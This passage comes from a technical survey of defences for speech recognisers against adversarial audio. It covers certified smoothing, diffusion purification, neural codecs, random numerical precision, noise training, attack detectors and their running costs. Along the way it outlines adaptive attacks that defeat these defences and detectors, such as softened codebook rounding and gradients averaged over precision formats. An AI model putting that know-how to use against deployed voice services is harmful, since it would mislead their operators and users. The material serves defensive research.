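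An attacker's sentence can receive a certificate. Olivier and Raj's targeted attacks on the smoothed DeepSpeech2 produced transcripts that differed from the attacker's text by an average word error rate (WER) of 6% to 8%. If the transcripts of the individual noisy copies were as close to that text, a certificate with a 10% WER limit could cover it.

A certified transcript may be wrong, but the radius R can still rule out an attack as the cause of a large error. If R is larger than any perturbation the attacker could have added, the original recording lies within R of the altered one, and the guarantee applies to it too. Transcripts of noisy copies of the original would then also be close to the certified sentence more often than not, so the attack cannot have replaced a very different sentence. For speech, this argument fails at realistic attack sizes. The calculated radius reaches about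 50 dB and tested attacks are about ten times larger, so a certified transcript could come from an attack or from ordinary speech.

The guarantee is even weaker against the many attacks that limit the change to each number in the recording, because the radius applies to the perturbation's total norm. Under a conversion given by Cullen and colleagues, a total radius of 0.076 for the ten-second recording covers every attack that changes each number by no more than 0.076/400, or 0.00019. The two PGD attacks that Żelasko and colleagues used on DeepSpeech2 and Espresso had limits of 0.001 and 0.01, about five and 50 times as high.

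Some harmless changes are also far outside the radius. Delaying a 1,000 Hz tone by one sample, or 1/16,000 of a second, produces a difference 39% as large as the tone's amplitude, an SNR of about 8 dB. No listener would notice the delay. An attacker can therefore shift, stretch or resynthesise speech in ways that are large by this measure but not obvious to a person. *Probabilistic Verification of Voice Anti-Spoofing Models* (2026) similarly argues that existing certificates generally cannot establish that fake-voice detectors are robust to speech from a neural generator, because no simple formula describes how the generator changes the sound.

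Publishing certificates may help an attacker, who can skip the region where the guarantee rules out success and search beyond it. Cullen and colleagues recommend showing certificates only to people with trusted access to the model. They consider the absence of a certificate the only reliable information a defender can act on. Attacked inputs may tend to have smaller certified radii because they often lie close to a decision boundary, but no theory establishes this.

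### The case for certificates

*Is Certifying ℓₚ Robustness Still Worthwhile?* (2023) defends research on guarantees of this kind. The term ℓₚ refers to a family of measures of perturbation size that includes the norm used here. The paper treats resistance to small perturbations as a minimum requirement for models in security-critical work, because a model without it is unsafe whatever other attacks exist. The narrowness of the test is therefore no reason to drop it. The paper also argues that certificates can end the cycle in which researchers publish a defence, others break it, and the first group repairs it.

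This second argument has some force for speech. The measured WER of smoothed DeepSpeech2 rose once the attack took account of the noise, and a better attack might raise it again. A certificate cannot go out of date in this way. Certificates would be most useful if they covered perturbations of the size that attackers use, but by the calculation above, that is far from achievable for long recordings.

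The 2023 paper also suggests that accuracy, robustness and certifiability may not fundamentally conflict, and that training for certificates is a promising way to make models robust. If so, a recogniser that tolerated much louder noise could have a larger certified radius without losing accuracy on clean speech. No one has yet shown this for speech at useful radii.

A defender can also add the noise to a compressed version of the audio. *Psychoacoustically Aligned Latent Smoothing for Adversarial Robustness of Full-Duplex Speech-to-Speech Dialogue Models* certifies decisions made from compressed audio, with more noise in some directions than in others. This uneven noise certified up to ten percentage points more cases than equal noise. The paper reports its proven guarantee separately from its attack results, because the measured robustness extends far beyond what the proof covers. The guarantee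 covers limited changes to the compressed audio. To extend it to the original recording, a defender would need to know how much a small change in the waveform can alter the compressed version.

*Position* acknowledges that any improvement in security is still an improvement, but argues that a supposed guarantee can lead an organisation to neglect other protections. Whether this happens depends on how the organisation presents and uses the certificate. A service that reported "no perturbation fainter than 50 dB" would mislead fewer people than one that called its transcripts "certified robust".

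### Certifying individual words

Cullen, Montague and Rubinstein, who co-wrote *Position*, have since applied the statistics of certification to the more modest task of finding out which words in a transcript to trust. In the method described in *What Was That Again?* (Cullen, Marchant and colleagues, 2026), an "audit" gathers evidence for including each word and for excluding competing ones, and a "tournament" then selects the best complete sentence. The method certifies individual words as well as sentences, so the rest of a sentence can keep its guarantee when one name is doubtful.

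The audit works like a series of bets, and its running total is what statisticians call wealth. A simple version shows why such a test can need few passes. It starts with one unit and bets, at even odds, that a given word will appear in the next noisy transcript. If the word appears no more than half the time, the chance of ever reaching 1,000 units is at most one in a thousand. Betting everything on each pass reaches 1,024 units after ten appearances in a row, but a single miss loses it all. Betting half takes 18 appearances in a row to pass 1,000 units, but a miss leaves half the total. The software can stop early on easy words and run more passes on difficult ones.

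Ten successes show only that the word usually appears under noise. The formula for p gives a probability just above one half, so the certified radius is almost zero. Certifying a word against a 50 dB perturbation of the ten-second recording would still take about 100,000 agreeing passes. But the test may be useful to a defender even without a certified radius. A word that keeps changing when the software adds noise is a good candidate for human review, whether the cause is an attacker or a bad microphone.

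Cullen and colleagues report that their method reduced WER by up to a relative 55% across four recogniser designs, which would take a WER of 10% down to 4.5%. Confidence scores also became a better guide to which transcripts contained errors. The 55% is a best case, and the abstract does not give the number of passes or the perturbation size behind it. The significance of the reduction also depends on the baseline. A single noisy pass makes more errors on clean speech than ordinary transcription does, so a 55% reduction from ordinary transcription would be a much larger improvement than the same reduction from one noisy pass.

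## Input cleaning, noise training and other cheaper defences

Adversarial training took seven to thirteen times as long as ordinary fine-tuning, and smoothing usually runs the recogniser 16 times per recording. Other defences need much less computation. A team can clean the audio before it reaches the recogniser, vary the recogniser's arithmetic, or train the recogniser on ordinary noise. It can also leave the transcript unchanged and only flag recordings that look attacked. Several of these methods look much weaker once the attacker takes them into account.

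### Cleaning the audio

A team can put a denoiser, a network that removes noise, in front of any recogniser without retraining the recogniser. CleanUNet, a standard denoiser, is meant for general noise rather than adversarial perturbations.

Diffusion purification adds noise to drown out the perturbation, then removes both. It relies on a diffusion model, a network that generates audio by starting from random noise and removing a little at a time. Wu, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Defending against Adversarial Audio via Diffusion Model*, applied the idea to audio. The software first mixes n steps' worth of noise into the recording x:

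x_n = √ā_n · x + √(1 − ā_n) · z

Here z is Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 1, and ā_n starts just below 1 and shrinks with each step. The diffusion model then runs the same n steps in reverse. Because it was trained on natural audio, it should restore the speech but not the perturbation.

More diffusion steps mask the perturbation better but also destroy more of the speech. Kühne, Kitchen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting and Defending Against Adversarial Attacks on Automatic Speech Recognition*, measured this trade-off on 900 English sentences from Common Voice. They used Carlini and Wagner's targeted attack to make Deep Speech, an older recogniser, output phrases such as "open all doors". They then purified the audio with DiffWave, an existing diffusion model. The table gives results for the longest sentences, which last six to seven seconds. The noise levels follow from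 DiffWave's settings, and the attack counts as successful only if the transcript matches the attacker's phrase exactly.

| Diffusion steps | Noise added (σ) | Clean CER (%) | CER under attack (%) | Attack success (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 13.9 | 75.3 | 94.3 |
| 1 | 0.010 | 26.0 | 64.4 | 0.03 |
| 2 | 0.017 | 35.2 | 60.0 | 0 |
| 5 | 0.039 | 52.5 | 55.6 | 0 |

With two purification steps, the attacker's phrase never appeared in the transcript. But the recogniser still got three in five characters wrong on attacked speech, and its character error rate on clean speech rose to two and a half times the original. With five steps, the error rate was almost the same on clean and attacked recordings, so the purifier was causing most of the errors.

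Nafez and colleagues tested both kinds of cleaning on a modern recogniser, Whisper-Medium with ordinary fine-tuning. They placed CleanUNet and the purifier, with the settings that Kühne and colleagues recommend, in front of the model. The table compares the results with those of adversarial training, as WER in per cent.

| Whisper-Medium version | Polish, clean | Polish, attacked | Portuguese, clean | Portuguese, attacked |
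|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 9.6 | 86.7 | 12.5 | 83.6 |
| With CleanUNet | 10.9 | 64.2 | 14.2 | 62.5 |
| With diffusion purifier | 23.1 | 51.8 | 29.4 | 54.4 |
| Standard adversarial fine-tuning | 12.9 | 44.0 | 16.1 | 42.9 |
| TransferBreaker | 12.0 | 24.2 | 15.1 | 21.7 |

The purifier more than doubled clean WER and still left about half the words wrong under attack. It reduced WER under attack by only about two points for each point it added to clean WER, compared with 12 to 17 points for CleanUNet and 24 to 26 for TransferBreaker. CleanUNet's ratio is about as good as that of standard adversarial fine-tuning, but it still left more than six words in ten wrong under attack, so its transcripts would be of little use.

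The two studies of the purifier agree better than their headline results suggest, because they measured different things. Kühne and colleagues counted how often the attacker's phrase appeared in the transcript, while Nafez and colleagues counted errors against what the speaker said. Purification easily disrupts a targeted attack, which succeeds only if every word comes out as planned, but recovering the original sentence is much harder.

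Neither study adapted its attack to the purifier or to CleanUNet. Kühne and colleagues computed their perturbations on Deep Speech without the purifier, and for this comparison Nafez and colleagues computed theirs on the public Whisper model. An attacker who also computed gradients through the cleaner might do much better, as attacks did against the denoiser that Joshi and colleagues tested.

Wu and colleagues ran adaptive attacks on purification. Their attack recomputed the intermediate results of the reverse process while calculating the gradient, because storing them all would use too much memory. They also tested an attack that averages over the random noise. Purification kept up to 20 percentage points more accuracy than adversarial training, and it worked better on the waveform than on the spectrogram. But they tested it on single-word commands, and a command recogniser can tolerate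 distortion that would garble a sentence because it only has to choose from a short list.

The defender does not have to train the purifier, and DiffWave has only about seven million parameters, but purifying each recording takes time. On an RTX 3060, a consumer graphics card, Deep Speech took 2.2 seconds to transcribe a long sentence. One purification step added 1.7 seconds and five steps added 4.8, so two steps would roughly double the total time, which is still far less than sixteen passes through the recogniser would take.

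A purifier built for longer speech might do less damage. *Detection-Guided Adaptive Purification with Diffusion Models for Robust Audio Deepfake Detection* (2026) describes one, WavePurifier, which cleans longer utterances hierarchically. According to the same paper, cleaning speech for recognition can erase the subtle traces that deepfake detectors rely on. A bank that transcribes calls and also screens them for cloned voices should therefore run its deepfake detector on the original audio.

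### Passing speech through a neural codec

A codec compresses audio and rebuilds it, losing some detail. Neural codecs use a network to convert the audio into vectors, then round those vectors in layers. Each layer rounds the error left by the layers before it.

An example with a single number shows how this can remove a perturbation. Suppose the network outputs 7.3. The first layer rounds this to 5, the nearest multiple of 5, leaving 2.3. The second rounds 2.3 to the nearest whole number, 2, leaving 0.3. A third layer that rounds to tenths keeps the 0.3. If an attacker changes 7.3 to 7.4, a two-layer codec outputs 5 + 2 = 7 in both cases, but a three-layer codec preserves the change. Real codecs round whole vectors to the nearest entry in a learned list, called a codebook.

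Using few layers removes more of the perturbation but also more of the speech. To find the best number, Prescott, Lertpetchpun and Narayanan (2026), in *Attack-Dependent Robustness of Neural Audio Codecs for Adversarial ASR*, ran three codecs, each with between 2 and 32 layers, in front of the base versions of Whisper and wav2vec 2.0. An intermediate number of layers generally worked best against the first attack, which was ordinary PGD computed on the recogniser alone.

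The next table gives WER in per cent for 1,000 LibriSpeech utterances. The attack could change each number in the audio by at most 0.001. All codecs ran at about 4.5 kilobits per second except MP3, whose minimum is 8. Without an attack or a codec, WER was 5.3% for Whisper and 3.9% for wav2vec 2.0.

| Codec | Whisper base | wav2vec 2.0 base |
|---|---|---|
| None | 38.5 | 10.1 |
| MP3 | 19.6 | 17.5 |
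| Opus | 19.2 | 16.7 |
| EnCodec, 6 layers | 10.5 | 5.7 |
| DAC, 6 layers | 11.1 | 6.3 |
| Mimi, 32 layers | 8.9 | 5.2 |

The neural codecs removed most of the errors that the attack added. The conventional codecs, MP3 and Opus, halved Whisper's word error rate but made wav2vec 2.0's higher than it was with no defence, because such heavy compression damaged the speech more than the attack did.

Attacking through a codec is difficult because rounding blocks the gradient. A tiny change to the input usually leaves the rounded value the same, so the gradient is zero almost everywhere. Attackers commonly work around this by running the real codec forwards but computing the gradient as if the codec passed the audio through unchanged. Under this attack, with a limit of 0.005, Whisper's WER was only 7.0% to 7.1% when the three neural codecs were used as defences.

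That result should make a tester suspicious, because an attacker who knew about the codec and could make changes five times as large did less damage than one who ignored the codec. Prescott and colleagues tracked the progress of the codec-aware attack and found that it had barely raised the recogniser's loss.

They then replaced the hard rounding, during the attack only, with a weighted average of the codebook entries. For a vector r and codebook entries e_1, e_2 and so on, the weight of entry j is:

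w_j = exp(−‖r − e_j‖² / τ) / Σ_k exp(−‖r − e_k‖² / τ)

Closer entries get more weight, and the average changes smoothly with the input, so it has a usable gradient. The attack gradually lowers τ from about 1.0 to 0.1, which brings the average closer to true rounding. The final test uses the unmodified codec.

This attack raised WER substantially for codecs with few or a moderate number of layers, and largely removed the advantage of an intermediate number. In many cases WER stayed flat or fell as layers were added, though not for DAC with Whisper. Prescott and colleagues used a single, untuned schedule for τ, so a determined attacker could probably do better. A team that chose six layers based on the first table would have tuned its defence to an attacker who didn't know about the defence.

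Codecs seem to degrade clean speech less than the purifier does. An attack should not reduce errors, so the 7% WER under the failed attack suggests that clean speech passed through these codecs would have a WER of at most about 7%, compared with 5.3% without a codec. The defence adds one run of the codec's encoder and decoder per recording, and the recogniser needs no retraining.

### Random numerical precision

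Pizarro, Narasimhan and colleagues (2026), in *Precision-Varying Prediction (PVP)*, found that changing the format in which a network's numbers are stored often disrupts a targeted attack. Such an attack makes the perturbation as faint as possible, so it may only just produce the attacker's text, and slightly different rounding can be enough to change the result. Their defence picks a format at random for each recording from FP32 (about seven significant digits), FP16 (about three) and BF16 (between two and three).

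Most models lose almost no accuracy on clean speech. With random formats, clean WER changed by no more than 0.02 points for the CTC, Transformer and Whisper models. For one older encoder-decoder model, trained in FP16, WER on clean LibriSpeech recordings rose from 2.9% to 3.8%, mainly because the model ran badly in BF16.

The protection is modest too. Across twelve English models, Carlini and Wagner's attack still produced the attacker's exact sentence between 34% and 73% of the time. When the defence chooses randomly among three formats, an attack computed for one of them will meet that format a third of the time, so the defence cannot do much better than 34%. Pizarro and colleagues measured WER against the attacker's text rather than the speaker's words. For a CTC model trained in FP32 it was only 11%, so the transcripts were still mostly what the attacker wanted.

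In the adaptive test, the attack minimised the average loss over all three formats, and it succeeded every time. On the German CTC models, the perturbations were only 1.0 to 2.4 dB louder than those of the ordinary attack. The attacker has to compute three gradients per step instead of one.

Pizarro and colleagues describe the method as virtually free, since it needs no training and only one pass. That holds for a service that runs in FP32. But the 16-bit formats are faster and use less memory, so a service that already runs entirely in FP16 would process a third of its audio more slowly.

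### Training with ordinary noise

Many teams already mix background noise into their training recordings to prepare a model for real conditions. Pizzi, Pizarro and Fischer (2024), in *Reassessing Noise Augmentation Methods in the Context of Adversarial Speech*, tested whether this also protects against attacks. They trained four architectures on 100 hours of LibriSpeech in three ways: with the recordings unchanged, with recordings sped up or slowed down by 5%, and with those speed changes plus background noise and echo.

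They then ran Carlini and Wagner's attack on 300 recordings for each model. Each cell in the table gives the result with unaltered training data, then with speed changes, noise and echo added to it. "Noisy WER" is the error rate with background noise and no attack. The last column gives the perturbation's SNR, averaged over short frames.

| Architecture | Clean WER (%) | Noisy WER (%) | Attack success (%) | SNR (dB) |
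|---|---|---|---|---|
| wav2vec 2.0 | 3.1 → 3.0 | 5.4 → 5.1 | 100 → 100 | 18.5 → 18.3 |
| Encoder-decoder 1 | 8.2 → 8.6 | 19.5 → 11.5 | 88 → 74 | 9.3 → 6.7 |
| Encoder-decoder 2 | 9.2 → 10.0 | 21.1 → 14.4 | 98 → 96 | 19.4 → 15.9 |
| Transformer | 9.9 → 8.5 | 19.9 → 18.9 | 100 → 100 | 28.9 → 27.6 |

The first encoder-decoder model gained the most, but the attack still succeeded on nearly three in four recordings. These figures are already for an attacker with full knowledge of the defence, because the attack used the noise-trained model's own gradients and there was no separate cleaner or detector to account for.

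Pizzi and colleagues attribute the small gains for wav2vec 2.0 and the Transformer to those models' greater reliance on pretrained parts, especially for extracting features from the sound. Wav2vec 2.0's pretraining data had also included noisy speech, so another 100 hours of it added little. Most teams today adapt a pretrained model, so their results are likely to be closer to those two rows than to the encoder-decoder ones.

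One result doesn't fit this explanation. With speed changes alone, an attacker had to add much more noise to fool wav2vec 2.0, lowering the SNR from 18.5 to 14.1 dB. But adding background noise and echo to the training data removed the benefit. The cause may be variation between individual training runs, but only repeating the training could confirm that.

Noise training is still worthwhile because mixing in a recorded sound takes almost no computation and no attack steps. It lowered WER on noisy speech for all four architectures and changed clean WER by less than 1.5 points in either direction. A team can justify it by the improvement on noisy speech alone, whether or not it also adds resistance to attack.

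### Flagging attacks instead of correcting them

A detector does not need to recover the right transcript. Kühne and colleagues transcribe each recording before and after purification and flag it if the CER between the two transcripts exceeds 57%. Pizarro and colleagues compare the transcripts from the three number formats in the same way, which takes three passes. Their method took 0.08 seconds per recording on a CTC model, compared with 7.36 seconds for an older detector that keeps adding noise until the transcript changes.

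The detector based on purification caught 94% to 98% of the attacks, depending on sentence length. It also flagged 19% to 24% of clean recordings, because purification often changes their transcripts too. For a long sentence, detection took 8.4 seconds, nearly four times as long as transcription alone.

Pizarro and colleagues score their detector by the probability that it rates a random attacked recording as more suspicious than a random clean one, so guessing would score 0.5. The detector scored above 0.9 for most CTC and encoder-decoder models but only 0.77 to 0.86 for Whisper. The adaptive attack lowered the score to 0.47 or 0.48 on the German CTC models.

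Combining detectors made evasion harder. DistriBlock, an earlier detector, measures how uncertain the recogniser is about each piece of its output. When Pizarro and colleagues measured this uncertainty in all three formats, the adaptive attack still got past the detector, but the SNR fell to between −0.5 and 3.6 dB, which means the perturbation was nearly as strong as the speech or stronger. A listener would hear it, but it could still go unnoticed in an unattended service.

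Even a much better detector would raise mostly false alarms if attacks are rare. Write a for the share of recordings under attack, d for the share of attacks that the detector catches and f for the share of clean recordings it flags by mistake. Then:

share of alarms that are real = d·a / (d·a + f·(1 − a))

Suppose a service transcribes ten million utterances and one in 100,000 is an attack, for a total of 100. A detector that catches every attack but also flags 1% of clean recordings would produce 99,999 false alarms, about a thousand for each real attack. If a reviewer spent 30 seconds on each alarm, finding the 100 attacks would take more than 800 hours. If the service rejected flagged recordings instead, users would have to repeat about 100,000 legitimate utterances. Many of these users would probably have unfamiliar accents or poor microphones, since these detectors look for unstable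 transcripts.

For half of the alarms to be real, the detector could flag only about one clean recording in 100,000. Confirming that rate with 95% confidence would take about 300,000 clean recordings with no false alarms. Kühne and colleagues tested 810 clean recordings, and Pizarro and colleagues tested 200 in English. A detector with no false alarms among 200 clean recordings could still have a true false-alarm rate of 1.5%.

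False alarms matter less if the service cleans flagged audio instead of rejecting it. The diffusion purifier raised Whisper-Medium's WER on clean Polish speech by 13.5 points. If a detector sent 1% of clean recordings through it, and those recordings were typical, the overall increase would be about 0.14 points. With the 22% average false-alarm rate that Kühne and colleagues measured, the increase would be about 3 points, more than the 2.4 that TransferBreaker added.

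## The running cost of a defended service

What a defence costs in use depends on how much audio a GPU can transcribe in an hour. Srivastav and colleagues define this throughput as:

throughput = total duration of the audio / time taken to transcribe it

The open models were run on an A100 data-centre GPU with 80 GB of memory, with up to 64 recordings in a batch. Whisper Large v3 transcribed 146 hours of audio per GPU-hour.

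Delay is the time between someone speaking and the words appearing. A system with high throughput can still have a long delay, because a recording in a large batch may have to wait for the others. Public figures for delay are scarce. NVIDIA's *Which Speech Recognition Models Deliver the Lowest Word Error Rates*, from June 2026, reports 0.04 seconds for one live stream and 0.067 seconds for 64 at once, but these are the company's claims about its own software.

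### The price of an hour of transcription

Runpod, a GPU rental company, charges $2.09 an hour for an A100 with 80 GB. Thunder Compute, a competitor, lists 13 providers with prices from $0.95 to $5.03. The table uses the Runpod price, assumes that the GPU is always busy, and leaves out the time needed for smoothing's word vote.

| Model | English WER (%) | Hours of audio per GPU-hour | GPU cost per hour of audio, one pass | Sixteen passes |
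|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whisper Large v3 | 7.44 | 146 | 1.4 cents | 23 cents |
| Whisper Large v3 Turbo | 7.83 | 200 | 1.0 cents | 17 cents |
| Cohere Transcribe | 5.42 | 525 | 0.4 cents | 6.4 cents |
| Parakeet TDT 0.6B v3 | 6.32 | 3,330 | 0.06 cents | 1.0 cents |

NVIDIA's small transducer Parakeet TDT, like Parakeet CTC, costs less to run with sixteen passes than Whisper Large v3 does with one. It also makes fewer errors on these English tests. An operator who can switch recognisers may therefore be able to use the savings to pay for smoothing. However, Whisper covers more languages, 99 to Parakeet's 25.

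These speeds are for recordings of up to about 30 seconds. On longer English recordings, such as company earnings calls, throughput fell to 68.6 times real time for Whisper Large v3 and 1,000 times for Parakeet TDT. Sixteen passes would cost 49 cents per hour of audio with Whisper and 3.3 cents with Parakeet.

Commercial transcription costs much more than the computing for a single pass. OpenAI charges 18 to 36 cents per hour of audio for recorded files and $1.02 an hour for live speech. Google Cloud's *Speech-to-Text pricing* starts at 96 cents an hour and falls to 24 cents for minutes beyond two million a month. Customers who can wait for their transcripts pay 18 cents an hour.

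These prices also have to cover staff, networks, spare capacity and profit. A provider selling transcription at 18 cents an hour would lose money if it ran Whisper Large v3 sixteen times for smoothing at the rental price above. At 96 cents an hour, a provider could cover the smoothing, which would take about a fifth of its revenue.

Smoothing becomes a serious expense for a very large service. Barnes and Ioannou (2023), in *Cloud Speech-to-Text V2 API and Chirp are now Generally Available*, wrote that Google's service processed over a billion minutes of speech a month, or about 17 million hours. Whisper Large v3 would need about 156 A100s running continuously to transcribe that much audio, with or without adversarial training. Sixteen-pass smoothing would raise that to about 2,500 and add roughly $3.6 million a month to the cost.

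### When smoothing becomes the dearer defence

If a recogniser transcribes 100 hours of audio per GPU-hour, one pass takes 0.01 GPU-hours per hour of audio. Smoothing with sixteen passes takes 0.16, so it adds 0.15.

Standard adversarial fine-tuning of Whisper-Medium on 30 hours of speech added about 10 GPU-hours over four passes through the data. Smoothing therefore becomes the dearer defence after about 66 hours of transcribed audio. A call centre with ten people on the phone for six or seven hours each would reach that in a day. For TransferBreaker, which added 19 GPU-hours, the figure is 127 hours of audio. In general, with N passes per recording:

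break-even hours of audio = extra training GPU-hours × throughput / (N − 1)

This formula treats all GPU-hours as equal, but training and transcription may run on different hardware. Nafez and colleagues trained on an RTX 4090, which rents for $0.89 an hour according to Runpod's *Rent NVIDIA RTX 4090 GPUs from $0.89/hr*. At that price, standard adversarial fine-tuning adds about $9 for 30 hours of training speech. If training time grows in proportion to the audio, it adds about $2,950 for 10,000 hours.

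The next table divides these amounts by the extra cost of smoothing on an A100. It uses the Whisper-Medium training cost for every model. Whisper Large v3 has about twice as many parameters and would take longer to train, so its true break-even points are later.

| Model used for transcription | Break-even, 30 hours of training speech | Break-even, 10,000 hours of training speech |
|---|---|---|
| Whisper Large v3 | 41 hours of audio | 13,800 hours of audio |
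| Whisper Large v3 Turbo | 57 | 18,900 |
| Cohere Transcribe | 148 | 49,500 |
| Parakeet TDT 0.6B v3 | 942 | 314,000 |

A call centre with 100 people, each on the phone for six hours a day, produces 600 hours of audio a day. With 10,000 hours of training speech, it would reach the break-even point in 23 working days with Whisper Large v3 and in about two years with Parakeet TDT. The call centre may well replace Parakeet before then, in which case smoothing would have been the cheaper defence.

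The number of passes matters just as much. Four passes add only a fifth as much computation as sixteen, so each break-even point comes five times as late. A single noisy pass adds almost no computation at transcription time, and it gave most of the protection in the smoothing experiments.

Smoothing also has a one-off cost, because it works much better with a model trained on noisy audio. Olivier and Raj fine-tuned an existing recogniser on such audio for one pass through the data. Doing the same for Whisper-Medium with 10,000 hours of speech would take about 140 GPU-hours, or $125.

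### Batches and idle capacity

An operator may already be paying for a GPU that is idle for part of the day. Suppose a small archive rents one A100 around the clock for about $50 a day and transcribes 200 hours of short recordings daily with Whisper Large v3. One pass per recording takes 1.4 hours of GPU time. Sixteen passes take 22 hours, so one GPU is still enough and smoothing adds nothing to the rental bill. At 500 hours of recordings a day, sixteen passes would take 55 hours and the archive would need three GPUs.

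This only works if the recordings don't have to be transcribed immediately. A live service has to rent enough GPUs for its busiest hour, and smoothing multiplies the work in that hour by sixteen, even if the GPUs sit idle at night. Google introduced a discounted tier for customers willing to wait up to 24 hours, and its current price is about 80% below the standard starting price. Barnes and Ioannou attribute the discount to capacity that would otherwise go unused.

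The throughput figures above are already based on batches of up to 64, so putting the sixteen copies into one batch would not reduce the costs in the tables.

### Smoothing a model that someone else runs

A customer of a commercial service can't change the model's weights, but can add noise to copies of a recording, upload them all and combine the transcripts. The service charges for every copy. At $0.0045 a minute, OpenAI's middle price for recorded files, sixteen copies of an hour of audio would cost $4.32, compared with $0.27 for one.

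Volume discounts reduce the extra cost. A Google Cloud customer with 200,000 minutes of audio a month pays $3,200 at the standard rate. Transcribing sixteen copies would bring the total to 3.2 million minutes, but most of those would fall into cheaper price bands, so the bill would be $25,800, about eight times as much. At the discounted rate for customers who can wait longer for transcripts, it would be $9,600. Combining the copies into one file as separate channels would not lower the bill, because Google charges for each channel.

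The customer also could not use noise training, which greatly reduced the errors that smoothing caused on clean speech. A newer commercial model may tolerate noise better, but the customer would have to test that and pay for each recording sixteen times.

### Live captions and voice assistants

Live captioning software shows words while the speaker is still talking and corrects them as more audio arrives. Captions that lag by more than a fraction of a second are hard to follow alongside the speaker. A voice assistant can wait until the end of a command, but any further delay makes the conversation feel slow.

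Running sixteen copies on an otherwise idle GPU might add less than 0.027 seconds, which is what going from one stream to 64 added in NVIDIA's figures. On a busy GPU, though, each person would take up sixteen streams, so capacity for 64 would serve only four people.

The word vote is harder to implement because ROVER, the voting procedure, lines up the transcripts by the time each word was spoken. Olivier and Raj got these times from the frames of their CTC model. Their encoder-decoder model does not output word times, so they estimated them, less precisely, from the parts of the audio that the model weighted most for each word.

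They also voted on finished transcripts, which a live captioner doesn't have. Suppose someone is saying "move the meeting to Thursday", and at one moment three copies read "move the", "move the meet" and "move the meeting". The third word is blank in one copy, "meet" in another and "meeting" in the last, so there is no winner. The software can show one of these and perhaps replace it a moment later, which makes the captions flicker, or it can wait until most copies agree, which makes them late. Updating the captions five times a second would also require 50 votes for a ten-second sentence instead of one.

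Waiting longer before committing to a word can make any live recogniser more accurate, because later sounds help to identify earlier ones. OpenAI says its GPT-Realtime-Whisper model is designed for developers who need to balance delay against accuracy. A vote would use up some of the time that the recogniser could otherwise spend waiting for later sounds.

A voice assistant that acts only on complete commands avoids most of this, since it can vote once, after the user stops talking. The problem returns if the assistant starts preparing an answer from partial transcripts, because the vote could change a word and the assistant could have to discard that work.

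No one appears to have published measurements of a smoothed live recogniser's delay or of how often its captions change. Adversarial training and a single noisy pass don't need a vote, so they avoid any delay or caption changes that voting might cause. The diffusion purifier looks too slow for live use, since even one cleaning step took well over a second.

### Phones and embedded devices

A recogniser on a phone, in a car or in a hearing aid has no spare servers to share the work. It usually handles one speaker at a time, so it has no other recordings to process in the same batch, and it shares its memory and battery with everything else on the device.

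Handy, a dictation app that runs models on the user's own computer, publishes a model comparison that gives some idea of the limits. The comparison lists two speeds for each model, apparently as multiples of real time on two kinds of hardware. The table shows how long sixteen consecutive passes would take at those speeds.

| Model | Size | Listed speeds | Time for sixteen passes over one second of speech |
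|---|---|---|---|
| Whisper-Medium | 0.77 GB | 4.3× and 1.1× | 3.7 s and 14.5 s |
| Whisper Large v3 Turbo | 0.83 GB | 3.4× and 0.8× | 4.7 s and 20 s |
| Parakeet TDT 0.6B v3 | 0.72 GB | 12.5× and 7.5× | 1.3 s and 2.1 s |

None of the three could keep up with live speech. At these speeds, Parakeet TDT could run twelve passes on the faster hardware and seven on the slower. Whisper-Medium could run four on the faster hardware and one on the slower. Phones and embedded chips are often slower than computers.

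Running the copies as a batch would be faster on hardware with unused processing power, because the chip could load each weight once and use it for all sixteen. The model takes up the same memory whether it processes one copy or sixteen at a time, but each copy in the batch needs its own space for intermediate results. On a device that barely has room for the model, even a batch of four may not fit.

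Energy use rises with computation. At 12.5 times real-time speed, one pass keeps the processor busy for 8% of the time someone is speaking. Eight passes would raise this to 64%, which would drain a battery much faster and might make the device slow down to avoid overheating. There seem to be no public measurements of the energy that smoothed speech recognition uses on a phone.

Adversarial training suits these devices better, but developers often compress a model before installing it. Whisper-Medium has about 800 million parameters, so a 0.77 GB version stores each in roughly one byte, half of what common 16-bit formats use. Rounding the weights this much could change how the model responds to small perturbations, so the team would need to test attacks on the compressed version rather than rely on results for the original. An attacker who can extract the model from a device also has white-box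 access, and adversarial training is weakest against white-box attacks.

### Retraining, testing and the choice of model

A team has to repeat adversarial training whenever it replaces the model. If it trains a separate model for each of ten languages and releases new versions every quarter, it needs 40 runs a year. With 30 hours of speech per language, TransferBreaker would add about 765 GPU-hours, or $680, a year to ordinary fine-tuning. With 10,000 hours per language, it would add about 255,000 GPU-hours, or $227,000.

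The break-even point applies to each language and each version separately. A service that transcribes thousands of hours of Polish but only 20 hours of Finnish between releases could spend less by smoothing the Finnish. But at 30 hours of training speech, the saving is only a few dollars, and maintaining two defences would cost more than that in staff time.

Testing a defended model can take more computing than training it. Olivier and Raj's attacks on Whisper medium took two minutes on an A100 for 200 steps. At that speed, a 50-step attack on four hours of five-second clips would take 24 GPU-hours. A team that tested attacks computed on the public model, on a copy trained with the same defence and on the defended model itself would need 72 GPU-hours, plus 21 to train the copy with TransferBreaker. The total of 93 GPU-hours is more than four times the 21 needed to train the defended model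 on 30 hours of speech. Attacking several clips in one batch could reduce the total.

Smoothing is even slower to test. The adaptive attack computes 16 gradients per step, which raises the 24 GPU-hours to 384, or about $800 for one attack. Testing only 100 clips would take 13 GPU-hours but make the result much less certain.

Computing probably makes up less of the cost of testing than staff time, since someone may have to design an adaptive attack for a new defence, as with the neural codecs. There are no public figures for how much staff time companies spend on this work or on maintaining a robust recogniser.

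Retraining and retesting also delay the switch to a better model. On the English tests, Cohere Transcribe has a WER about two points lower than Whisper Large v3. A team that kept a robust version of the older model because it lacked the resources to repeat the work might lose nearly as much accuracy as it would from TransferBreaker itself, which reduced accuracy by an average of 2.5 points in a different set of languages.

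Customers also can't adversarially train a hosted model if they can't change its weights. OpenAI is winding down its fine-tuning platform and has closed it to new users. It lists training prices only for two versions of GPT-4.1, not for its transcription models. A provider could adversarially train its own model, but customers would have to rely on the provider to do it and to report the results.

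The accuracy a customer loses by avoiding hosted models depends on the task. In the comparison by Srivastav and colleagues, the best open model is about as accurate as the best closed one on short English recordings, with a WER of 5.42% against 5.47%. Averaged over five other European languages, the best open model has a WER of 3.70% and the best closed one 2.67%. For long English recordings, the figures are 9.73% and 7.32%. A company that transcribes hour-long meetings could therefore add 2.4 percentage points to its error rate by switching to an open model, before any increase from adversarial training.

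## How exposed deployed speech systems are to attack

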